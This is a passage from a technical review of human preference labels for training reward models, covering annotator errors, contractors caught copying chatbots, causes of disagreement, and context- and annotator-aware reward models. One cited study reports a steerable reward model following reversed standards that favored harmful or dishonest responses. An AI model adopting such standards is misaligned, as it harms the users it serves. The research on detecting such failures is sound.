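Unpopular labels were more likely to be errors, but discarding the 100 least popular would have removed 58 that the annotators who gave them stood by. GPT-4 nearly matched the annotators' peers at finding errors in the top 100, but the peers did better over the whole ranking, with an average precision of 46.5% against 31.3%. The training-based methods used only the labels, so GPT-4's advantage over them may come partly from having the explanations. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and may find more errors.

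### What preference data would need

For inference items, annotators can check a reason against the two statements and the definitions of the labels. Reasons for preferences are harder to check. "A gets the interest rate wrong" is either true or false, but "A is shorter" may be true and still not persuade another annotator to prefer A. If reviewers only judge whether a reason "makes sense", those who like detail may reject "A is shorter" because their tastes differ. A version of this check for preferences would therefore ask reviewers whether the reason's factual claim is true and whether the instructions allow that reason to count, separately from whether they would have chosen the same response.

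It would also help to have annotators judge their own reason before and after they see anyone else's, and to record both verdicts. A reason they reject at once was probably a slip. If they reject it only after reading the others, they may have noticed something new or given in to the group. A reward model could then take the factual claims and the accepted criteria as inputs, which would let it predict part of a split that was previously unexplained.

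The time required limits how widely developers can do this. The two rounds took each of the four annotators about 41 hours, or about 164 hours in total for 500 short items, which is about 20 minutes per item. At that rate, 30,000 comparisons would take nearly 10,000 hours, and long responses would take more. A developer could run the procedure on a sample, then use the results to estimate how common errors are or to test an error detector.

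### When the labels come from a chatbot

All of these methods assume that the labels reflect a person's judgment. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). One contractor admitted doing this and shared what they presented as a termination letter, and another said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. The report doesn't establish what share of the labels AI produced.

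Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection tools as unreliable. Apart from speed, these clues appear only in written text, so a bare choice between A and B doesn't contain them.

Statistical methods can catch some bad labels more easily than others. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Dawid-Skene would estimate an accuracy near 50% for random choices. For someone who always picked the worst response, it would estimate an accuracy far below 50% and could then reverse their labels.

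Copying a chatbot is harder to detect because the copier's choices are consistent and often sensible. In the example with five annotators, suppose the three who chose short answers all pasted the comparisons into the same chatbot. The labels would not change, so Dawid-Skene would still rate the copiers 100% accurate and the two honest annotators 60%. NUTMEG would do no better if it treated the copiers as a group.

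Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested ways to detect cheating annotators on 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two ordinary annotators and two experts. They replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common rating. A cheater who copied GPT-4 could look better than an expert, because GPT-4's ratings were more closely related to a human's than two experts' ratings were to each other. The researchers measured how often a reliability score ranked a real annotator above a cheater, where 50% is chance. Dawid-Skene's score did so 68% of the time on average, but 41% or less in the worst tenth of trials.

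Their own method averaged 85%. The developer first asks a language model to judge the same comparisons. Suppose the model prefers A in two of them. An annotator who copies the model will choose A in both, so their answer to the first matches a colleague's answer to the first about as often as it matches the colleague's answer to the second. Two annotators who read the responses match more often on the same comparison, because they notice some of the same things that the model missed. The score is the difference between the match rate on the same comparison and the match rate across two comparisons where the model gave the same answer.

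The 85% figure applies when the developer queries the same model the cheaters used. Querying a different model leaves more of the cheaters' agreement unexplained. The method also isn't designed to catch people who form their own view and then blend it with the chatbot's, and AI can influence even annotators who are allowed to use it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labeled subjective items, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions pulled people's labels toward the model's and made people more confident but not faster, so neither confidence nor speed would reveal the influence.

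Zhang's score also rewards agreement with other annotators, so an honest person with unusual tastes may score as low as a cheater. Developers could check low scorers by having them judge some comparisons in a supervised session without access to AI. Someone with a real minority preference should make choices similar to their earlier ones, while someone who had been copying would have to use their own judgment.

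## Context that the label leaves out

Annotators with the same tastes can disagree for reasons the label doesn't record. They may picture different users, such as a student preparing for an exam or someone who wants a quick answer. They may also understand the task differently, because one is following an older version of the instructions or defines "helpful" differently.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that developers choose criteria and instructions in very different ways and often don't state their reasons. A model can learn from any of this information if the developer records it with the label.

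### Ten causes of disagreement in two datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read comparisons that had divided annotators to look for the causes of disagreement. The comparisons came from two datasets built mostly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four annotators, who could declare a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

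Under one definition, preferences diverge when annotators disagree about which response is better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. This happened in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset. The last column below, which is not part of their list, suggests what a developer could record or check in each case.

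| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | How much detail the user wants |
| Format | 20% | 32% | How the user will use the text |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Which task the user meant |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | A fact check |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Whose taste it is |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | The user's background |
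| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | A policy on how to refuse |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | A policy on what to refuse |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | The same policy |
| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% | What the model can do |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because a comparison can have several causes.

The effect of omitted context is easiest to see when the prompt is underspecified. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A note saying that the user wanted a simulation would settle the choice. By contrast, when a user asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", the annotators were choosing between two nonsense poems, and knowing the user's purpose would hardly help them decide.

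Verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement, could reflect an annotator's general taste or the context they assumed. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses had 356 and 53 words. An annotator who chose the short one may dislike long answers in general or may have pictured a shopper in a hurry. A developer could test this by giving the same annotator the same pair with different descriptions of the user.

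The share of disagreement that context could resolve depends on how one classifies verbosity and format. Underspecified prompts and complexity together affect 20% to 30% of the diverging MultiPref comparisons, depending on how much the two overlap. With verbosity and format included, the share could be as high as 88%.

The causes of disagreement are also uncertain, because the researchers inferred them from the text and didn't ask the annotators. When three researchers independently coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The researchers also coded only comparisons that annotators had disagreed on. Responses often differ in length even when all annotators agree, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement.

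Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than errors. They also find that standard reward models favor one response about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree. But each annotator judged a comparison only once, so some of the apparent differences in preference may come from annotators who would have answered differently a second time.

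Annotators can quickly pick a reason from a short list, but their answers may not explain much. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had annotators mark their chosen response as more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or better for some other reason. The link between these reasons and whether annotators agreed just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Annotators who choose "more helpful" can also have different ideas of what the user needed.

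### The same people, asked in a different way

The format of the question is also part of the context. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 comparisons in two formats. In one, students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose A, B or neither. The same two students judged each comparison in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked them about "quality" and deliberately didn't define it.

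Students did not clearly agree more in one format than in the other. Pairs of students made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared the responses directly, and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred their choices from their ratings. A student's own choices in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved "neither", and the match rises to 88% if "neither" counts as compatible with any choice.

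The students also disagreed on different comparisons in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a comparison ambiguous if two students' answers were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous comparisons was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was 0.2. They conclude that few comparisons are ambiguous in every format, and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the comparison.

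That conclusion needs a baseline in which the same format is used twice, which the study lacks. Two labels give only a very rough measure of disagreement. If preference rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and students answered independently each time, whether two students disagreed in one round would have a correlation of only 0.1 with whether they disagreed in the next, even with the same format. Students with firm opinions would raise that correlation, but nobody measured by how much. The study varied the annotators only by substituting language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the effect of hiring different people.

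*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) includes such a baseline for language models that label text. It runs each task design three times, then compares agreement between runs with agreement between designs. The same method would work with human annotators.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that a task's format affects its labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), researchers randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language. The share of texts labeled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the predictions of models trained on the labels. A developer who combines labels from several versions of an interface should record which version each label came from, so that a model can learn the version's effect.

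### Different readings of one criterion

Annotators can also apply different rules even when they see the same interface and instructions. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two sets of labels for 50 items. The two sets matched closely on whether a response sounded natural (kappa of 0.870) but much less on whether its length was right (0.506), mainly because the line between "just right" and "too brief" is hard to draw. On factual accuracy (0.622), the disputes were typically about whether an omission counted as a factual gap. A written rule about omissions could make many of those labels predictable.

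Discussing a criterion can help annotators agree on it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators judged 120 records of AI agents at work. On one criterion they agreed 65.0% of the time. They then met once to clarify the guideline and labeled the records again, and agreement rose to 74.2%. Disagreement fell by about a quarter after the meeting, but there was no comparison group that relabeled without meeting. Both annotators also answered "yes" at least 69% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. The reported kappa of 0.306 implies chance agreement on about 63% of the records.

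*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find which criteria need this kind of attention. The researchers split a broad judgment into yes-or-no questions, and every annotator answers every question about every item. For each question, they look only at items where at least one annotator said yes. Otherwise a question that rarely applies would look clear because everyone usually answers no. They then check how often an item gets a yes on questions from supposedly separate categories.

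They applied this to sentences from commercial documents, using nine questions about three kinds of sales argument, such as cost savings or safety. Most of the instability came from a few questions. Of the sentences that fit at least one category, nearly half fit more than one, so annotators who had to pick a single category could disagree even when they read the sentence the same way.

The same approach would help with preference labels. Annotators could say which of two explanations of compound interest, A or B, is easier for a beginner and which is more complete. If they all name A for the first and B for the second, they agree about the responses, and their overall preferences differ only because they put different qualities first. Telling them which quality matters for this user should then remove the disagreement. If they split on "easier for a beginner", either that question needs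 a better definition or they find different things easy. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these two causes.

Unclear guidelines can still cause disagreement after they have been refined. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that clarified its rules on about 50 pilot examples before five people labeled each item. The paper argues that unclear guidelines can't be the main cause of the remaining disagreement, because all five people chose different labels on only about 1% of items. But if a rule is unclear because it has two plausible readings, annotators will split between two labels, such as three to two, and never choose five different ones.

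Ambiguous rules also affect AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of annotators. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give the example of "minimize harm", which could mean only physical harm or could also include emotional and reputational harm. They tested two remedies borrowed from law on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The first rewrites ambiguous rules until a panel of language models disagrees less about how they apply. The second keeps the wording and tells the models how to interpret it. Both made the panel significantly more consistent. However, the models can agree on a reading that the rule's writers never intended, so someone still has to check the new wording.

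### Reward models that read the context

Once the context is written down, a reward model can take it as input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides preference modeling into two steps, first identifying the context and then judging the responses in that context.

Let p(z) be the chance of context z given the prompt, and Δ(z) the true score gap between A and B in that context. A hat marks the model's estimate. If the goal is the average gap over all contexts, then

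error in the average gap ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging responses when the context is known. The second is the error from guessing the context, which is larger when the context strongly affects the choice.

Suppose the gap is +2 for a user who wants a quick explanation and −2 for a user with an exam, and 70% of users want the quick one. The average gap is then 0.8. A model that has both gaps right but assigns equal probability to the two kinds of user will estimate 0. The first sum is zero, so the whole error comes from the second, which is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Correcting it requires information about who is asking, and more labels on how each kind of user would choose wouldn't help.

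To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 examples in which the context reverses the preference. One prompt is for an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. The writer is a student in a nutrition class in one scenario and a student entering a business competition in the other. One response covers vitamins and history, and the other covers sales. Each pair of responses comes with two contexts, one favoring each response, so a model that doesn't use the context can get only about half right. When people checked 100 examples of each type, they agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time.

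The researchers added the context to the input, had most of the models score each response separately, and counted the higher-scoring one as the model's choice. GPT-4 Turbo was right 90.1% of the time when the context was a short criterion and 74.8% when it was a scenario that only implied what mattered. A much smaller model trained on similar examples reached 98.5% and 96.2%. On another set of comparisons with contexts, its accuracy rose from 67.9% before training to 78.7% after.

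Context had little effect on some models' judgments. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons that people had judged on a public chatbot site and added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings. A model that followed the instruction would usually choose the response the human had rejected. The reward model UltraRM agreed with the human 77.1% of the time without the instruction and 71.9% with it.

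Later tests made the relevant fact harder to find. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), by Ghate, Liu and colleagues, paired 165,888 generated comparisons with profiles containing about 200 statements about a user's values and four about their style preferences. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with over 99% when they saw only the relevant statements. The 99% is partly a product of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was always right given the relevant statements. Even so, the gap shows that a model given everything known about a user can struggle to find what is relevant.

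A model can be highly accurate without using its context, since the usual answer may happen to be right. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter test for models that see examples of a user's past choices. The researchers take cases the model gets right, reverse past choices so that the correct answer should also reverse, and count how often the model's prediction reverses too.

A model can also follow its context too readily. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) learns a standard from examples in its input. It followed reversed standards with up to 89% accuracy, even when the examples favored more harmful or dishonest responses. A developer who trains a model to adapt to context must therefore decide which contexts should have no effect.

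### Assigning contexts at random

These results show that models can use supplied context, but they don't measure how much human disagreement comes from missing context. An experiment could measure this by taking comparisons that divided annotators and randomly assigning new annotators to different versions of each prompt. One group would see the original prompt and responses. Two other groups would also see added context, which should favor one response for the first group and the other response for the second. A fourth group would see the original with an irrelevant detail of similar length, in case extra text alone changes how people judge.

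For the compound-interest comparison, some possible results are:

| Original prompt | Quick answer needed | Exam tomorrow | Disagreement left when the purpose is stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% choose A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% choose A | 70% | 70% | 42% |
| 70% choose A | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 70% choose A | 90% | 90% | 18% |

The last column gives the chance that two annotators who see the same purpose disagree, which is 42% for the original prompt. Stating the purpose removes all disagreement in the first row and none in the second. Disagreement falls by the same amount in the third and fourth rows, but only the third is consistent with the original annotators having imagined these two kinds of user. In the fourth, each purpose raises the share choosing A from 70% to 90%. Any mixture of the two groups would also choose A 90% of the time, so something else must explain the original split.

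Even the result in the first row wouldn't prove that the original annotators had pictured different users, because a clear purpose might override differences in taste that had divided them. Which explanation is right matters less for a reward model, because the label becomes predictable either way.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) came closest to running this experiment. They used language models to add context to vague prompts, in the form of follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might say that the user has high blood pressure. They randomly assigned people to judge responses with or without the context. For each of three pairs of language models, three people in each setting judged each of 100 comparisons.

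When people saw the same kind of responses with added context, the share of judgments matching the majority rose from 70.7% to 75.0% for one pair of models, 66.0% to 71.3% for the second, and 71.3% to 74.0% for the third. None of these increases was statistically significant. If every comparison were either a two-to-one split or unanimous, the first increase would mean that 13 in 100 comparisons had become unanimous.

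The study may understate the effect of context, because the prompts weren't chosen for causing disagreement and the two responses often met the user's needs equally well. It may also overstate the effect, because people who saw the context first had to check each response against every follow-up answer, and this checklist alone could have made them more consistent. Each prompt had only one context, so the study can't show whether an opposing context would have reversed people's choices.

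*PairPref* (2026) pairs a user's known preference, such as a liking for short answers, with two opposing situations that should change which reply fits. Two annotators agreed in 99.25% of 400 situations about whether the preference applied. They agreed less about which replies were acceptable, with an average overlap of 0.77 between their selections. The researchers had revised 112 of the situations beforehand, and nobody judged the examples without a situation, so the study can't show how much disagreement the situations removed.

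Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on ordinary preference data, though it needn't be expensive. Using 200 comparisons, four versions of each and five annotators per version would take 4,000 judgments, compared with the 2,700 that Malaviya and colleagues collected. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes a similar design for testing how a criterion is read. It gives language models competing definitions of a concept and compares the resulting changes in their labels with those caused by paraphrasing alone. A version with human annotators would show how much of their disagreement comes from the definition.

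### Contexts invented after the choice

Someone who has seen a label can always write a context that explains it. If an annotator chose B, we can suppose they imagined a user who would like B. In the extreme case that Pitis and colleagues consider, the context states which response is preferred. Judging the responses is then trivial, but guessing the context is as hard as the original problem.

For comparisons from the chatbot site, GPT-4 wrote a likely context from the prompt and the two responses. Adding this context raised the trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but most of that gain probably came from the context revealing the person's choice.

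A fair test of a context is whether it predicts choices that its writer hasn't seen. Pitis and colleagues ran this test with five simulated users. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of each user from 32 of their choices, and the trained model used the profile to predict their choices on other prompts. Accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 76.2% with the inferred profile and 80.3% with the true one.

Annotators can invent explanations too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" to Venus. Shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Some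 participants probably noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. But if a developer asks annotators afterward which user they had in mind, they could easily invent an answer that fits the label.

It would be safer to ask after annotators read the prompt but before they see the responses. The question might lead them to picture a user they wouldn't otherwise consider, so the developer should ask only a random half and check whether the two halves choose differently.

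## Models that take the annotator into account

Annotators can disagree even when they read the same instructions and know what the user wants. To predict this kind of disagreement, an annotator-conditioned model uses information about the annotator as well as the comparison. Training one requires a record of which labels came from the same person, and anonymous data lack this record.

### From one number per person to a separate output

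The simplest design adds one number per annotator. On a rating scale, this number can account for an annotator's habit of giving everything high scores. In a comparison, a number added to both responses' scores cancels out, but one added only to the left response's score can capture an annotator's habit of picking the response on the left.

Another simple design multiplies the score gap by the annotator's reliability. Someone with a reliability of 0.5 treats a gap of 2 as a gap of 1, and so picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time instead of 88%. This design can't represent two careful people who want different things. A negative reliability would reverse all of a person's preferences, so if the scores favor short, correct answers, someone modeled as preferring long answers would also be modeled as preferring wrong ones.

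Giving each annotator a separate output removes this limit. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) trained a shared language model with a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. The heads share what the model learns about language, and each one learns one person's judgments. This works best with a few annotators who each give many labels.

Demographic features let a model pool labels from similar people. Jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022) uses the text and each annotator's identity and demographics to predict how that annotator would label an item. The developer decides who sits on the jury, for example how many women or older people, and the model predicts the jury's verdict. A majority vote also depends on who the annotators are, but jury learning makes the choice of annotators explicit.

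Many newer models use each annotator's labels to learn a vector, or list of numbers, for that person. Annotators who make similar choices get similar vectors, even if nobody can say what else they have in common.

### Shared reward functions with personal weights

A low-rank model assumes that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn K reward functions that everyone shares, R₁ to R_K, and a weight on each function for each annotator z:

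r_z(response) = w_z1 × R₁(response) + … + w_zK × R_K(response)

The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between r_z(A) and r_z(B) into the probability that this annotator chooses A. LoRe represents each response by 4,096 numbers, so a separate head for each person would need 4,096 weights. With eight shared functions, each person needs only eight weights.

Suppose Ana and Ben judge the compound-interest comparison, and B is 100 words longer than A. R₁ is a response's length in hundreds of words, and R₂ is 1 if the response is free of errors and 0 if it isn't. Ana's weights are −2 and 3, and Ben's are 2 and 3. Both responses are correct, so only length matters:

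| Annotator | Weight on length | Gap in favor of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2 | (−2) × (−1) = 2 | 88% |
| Ben | 2 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | 12% |
| Both, without names | | 0 | 50% |

A model that ignores who is choosing gives A and B equal scores and does no better than chance. A model that is also given the annotator's name can predict each person's usual choice, which is right 88% of the time. Of the total variance of 0.25, 0.145 comes from disagreement between Ana and Ben, and the other 0.105 remains unpredictable even when the model is given the name.

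If B contained an error, R₂ would add 3 to both gaps. Ana would then choose A 99% of the time and Ben 73%. The model can learn from both of them that errors are bad, even though they disagree about length.

LoRe could not give Ana a negative weight, because it requires each person's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to one. It therefore needs one function that rewards length and another that rewards brevity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights. On simulated users with opposing tastes, its method was 89.0% accurate with a single shared function. LoRe was at chance with one function and 88.8% accurate with two.

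*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) models each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared functions. The model learns these functions from annotators' choices, so annotators don't have to explain their criteria. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same weighted sum. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead shares structure among the adjustments that training makes to each person's reward model.

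### Inferring a new person's preferences

For a new annotator, the shared functions stay fixed and the model estimates only the weights. Suppose the newcomer is equally likely to have Ana's weights or Ben's. If they choose the shorter response once, there is an 88% chance that they have Ana's. The probability that they choose the shorter response next time is then 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. After two such choices, this probability is 87%, close to the maximum of 88%. Real annotators don't come in two known types, so learning their weights takes more examples.

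In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without a separate fitting step for each new person. They prove that a simplified transformer can remain wrong about a new person's preferences even after unlimited examples. It averages the person's choices, and that average changes little once preferences are strong. For example, doubling the reward gap between options A and B from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing A only from 88% to 98%. The network's fixed linear rule can't correct for this flattening for everyone.

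The paper presents this as a limit of binary labels, but the proof covers only a single layer with linear attention. Under the paper's assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a new person's weights from enough labels of the same kind.

Sun and colleagues propose recording response times, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. In the decision model they use, the average choice (each coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time is exactly twice the gap. When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the average choice rises only from 0.76 to 0.96, but the average time falls from 0.19 to 0.12 in the model's units, so the ratio doubles from 4 to 8.

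They tested this on 42 people who chose between food gambles, each offering an equal chance of two items. With 16 example choices, accuracy on new people was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without. The model also received each person's earlier ratings of the foods, so it already had direct information about their tastes. With long chatbot responses, the time an annotator takes would probably depend more on reading than on how strongly they prefer one response.

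### How to test for individual preferences

A fair test of a personalized model keeps some of each person's labels out of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), for example, infers a user's preferences from one set of labels and predicts a separate set. The personalized model should also beat a model trained on the same labels without annotator identities, because any training on the new dataset might help it beat a general-purpose reward model.

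Another common check, the shuffled-identity control, gives the model the wrong person's identity or history. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model hasn't learned anything useful about individuals. The size of a fall is harder to interpret. In an earlier example, three-quarters of annotators chose A 90% of the time, and the rest chose B 90% of the time. A model that predicts the likelier choice would have these accuracies:

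| Information about the annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Their own usual choice | 90% |
| None | 70% |
| A random person's usual choice | 60% |

A model given the wrong annotator's identity is less accurate than one given no identity, because it applies another annotator's preferences. The correct identity improves accuracy by 20 points over no identity, but comparing only against shuffled identities would suggest a gain of 30.

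Shuffling histories between users can also change their subject matter. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into categories using a user's earlier articles. It was 79.4% accurate with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random user's. A model trained without histories reached 77.1%, so the real gain from using a history was 2.3 points, not 10.1. They then built substitute histories from other people's articles, matching the original categories and text as closely as they could. Replacing the user's own history with these reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points.

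For users outside the training data, using a person's own history scored only 0.65 points higher than using a similar user's, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The task isn't preference prediction, but the same problem can arise there when annotators choose their own topics, as they did in PRISM. Researchers can avoid it by swapping identities only between annotators who judged the same comparisons.

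Repeat labels show how much a personalized model could gain. If annotators make the same choice again with probability s, the best possible accuracy from knowing each person's usual choices is between s and (1 + √(2s − 1))/2. It is highest when everyone is equally consistent, and lowest when some people never change their answer and the rest choose at random. Ignoring ties, the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a best possible accuracy between 68% and the 80% calculated earlier.

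### Results on preference data

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single Bradley-Terry model, with only about four examples from each person. Eldagla and colleagues later found a bug in LoRe's released code. It stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When both responses were formatted alike, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. Eldagla and colleagues say that correspondence with the LoRe team indicates the bug affected the published figures.

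Bose and colleagues also reported a gain of 2.8 points on Reddit summaries judged by 40 workers, but Eldagla's team didn't rerun that experiment.

Eldagla and colleagues tested their own method on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. On Community Alignment, the method was about 3 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, but all of the gain came from the shared part, and adding the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On both datasets, another person's weights predicted someone's choices about as well as their own did. On simulated users with built-in differences, a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's.

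Lack of data doesn't fully explain this result. The 200 people in the Community Alignment sample had a median of 225 comparisons each, and the personal part didn't help even for those with at least 250. The researchers also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, with opposite signs for two groups of users. With 15 comparisons per person, personal weights predicted choices with 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a single set of weights for everyone. So the method would probably have detected a real preference that strong and simple.

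People in these datasets may still have different preferences. The method could have missed weaker or more complicated ones, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge. It also relied on a frozen reward model's representation of each response, which may omit details that matter only to some people. Individuals may also be too inconsistent to predict, as the different PRISM ratings for identical responses suggest.

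### Results from LeWiDi-2025

Information about individual annotators helped more in the LeWiDi-2025 competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025). In one of its two tasks, teams predicted how each annotator would label a text. The table compares the lowest error on each dataset with the error from always predicting the most common label. For sarcasm and paraphrases, the error is the average distance from the annotator's actual rating, as a share of the rating scale. For the other two datasets, it is the share of wrong predictions.

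| What annotators judged | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Baseline error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | about 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | about 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Whether two questions are paraphrases, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Natural language inference | 4 | about 480 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The baseline ignores the text, so a team could beat it without learning anything about individual annotators. Even so, only the winning team beat it by a statistically significant margin on irony.

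Better evidence comes from experiments in which teams removed part of a model's input. The winning team gave its language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the input. Leonardelli and colleagues report that including these labels produced large gains across the datasets, while including demographics made almost no difference. The three highest-ranked teams also predicted the overall spread of labels by combining their predictions for individual annotators.

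On the paraphrase and inference data, the leading teams' models also used explanations that annotators had written for their labels. An explanation can reveal the label it justifies, so the models' low errors may overstate how well a model could predict an annotator's choice in advance. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new annotators.

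### Groups, values and demographics

Grouping annotators gives a model more data to learn from than one person provides. NUTMEG estimates a separate answer for each group. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) instead learn a vector for each group and add it to the model's representation of the text. They form groups from annotators' demographics, a list of human values, or the reasons annotators give.

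Adding demographic groups to the model raised its AUC on both datasets tested. For two classes, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations rated for safety, AUC rose from 0.68 without groups to 0.75 with them. On D3CODE, a set of social media posts rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people from eight regions, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.63. Predictions of minority labels on D3CODE got worse, with their score falling from 0.31 to 0.26.

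On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, accuracy rose from 60% to 64%. The groups in this test were seven values, such as "Empathy & Helpfulness", attached to the labels and not to known annotators. To predict a new choice, a developer would need to know which value the annotator would apply. The tests with groups based on reasons have a similar problem, because the reason for a test label determined its group, and in practice an annotator would give the reason only after choosing.

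Demographics can predict little about an annotator's preferences even when groups differ noticeably. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men prefer the shorter of two answers. In a panel with equal numbers of each, knowing an annotator's gender raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to 60% but explains only 4% of the variance, with the rest among annotators of the same gender. In PluriHarms, the recorded traits explained even less of the variance.

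Demographic data did help some LeWiDi teams. One found that nationality and ethnicity improved its model, and another benefited more from background data when there were few annotators. With only four annotators, age, gender and nationality together may identify a person, and the model can then use them as an annotator ID.

### Why simulated users flatter these methods

LoRe was most accurate on simulated users. In the most diverse population, it was 93.8% accurate, compared with 86.4% for a single reward model. Each simulated user scored responses by combining ten existing reward models, using nonnegative weights that added up to one, which is the same form LoRe assumes. The simulated users also chose consistently, and each comparison was between their highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight. Real people may have tastes that don't fit the formula, and they often compare responses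 of similar quality.

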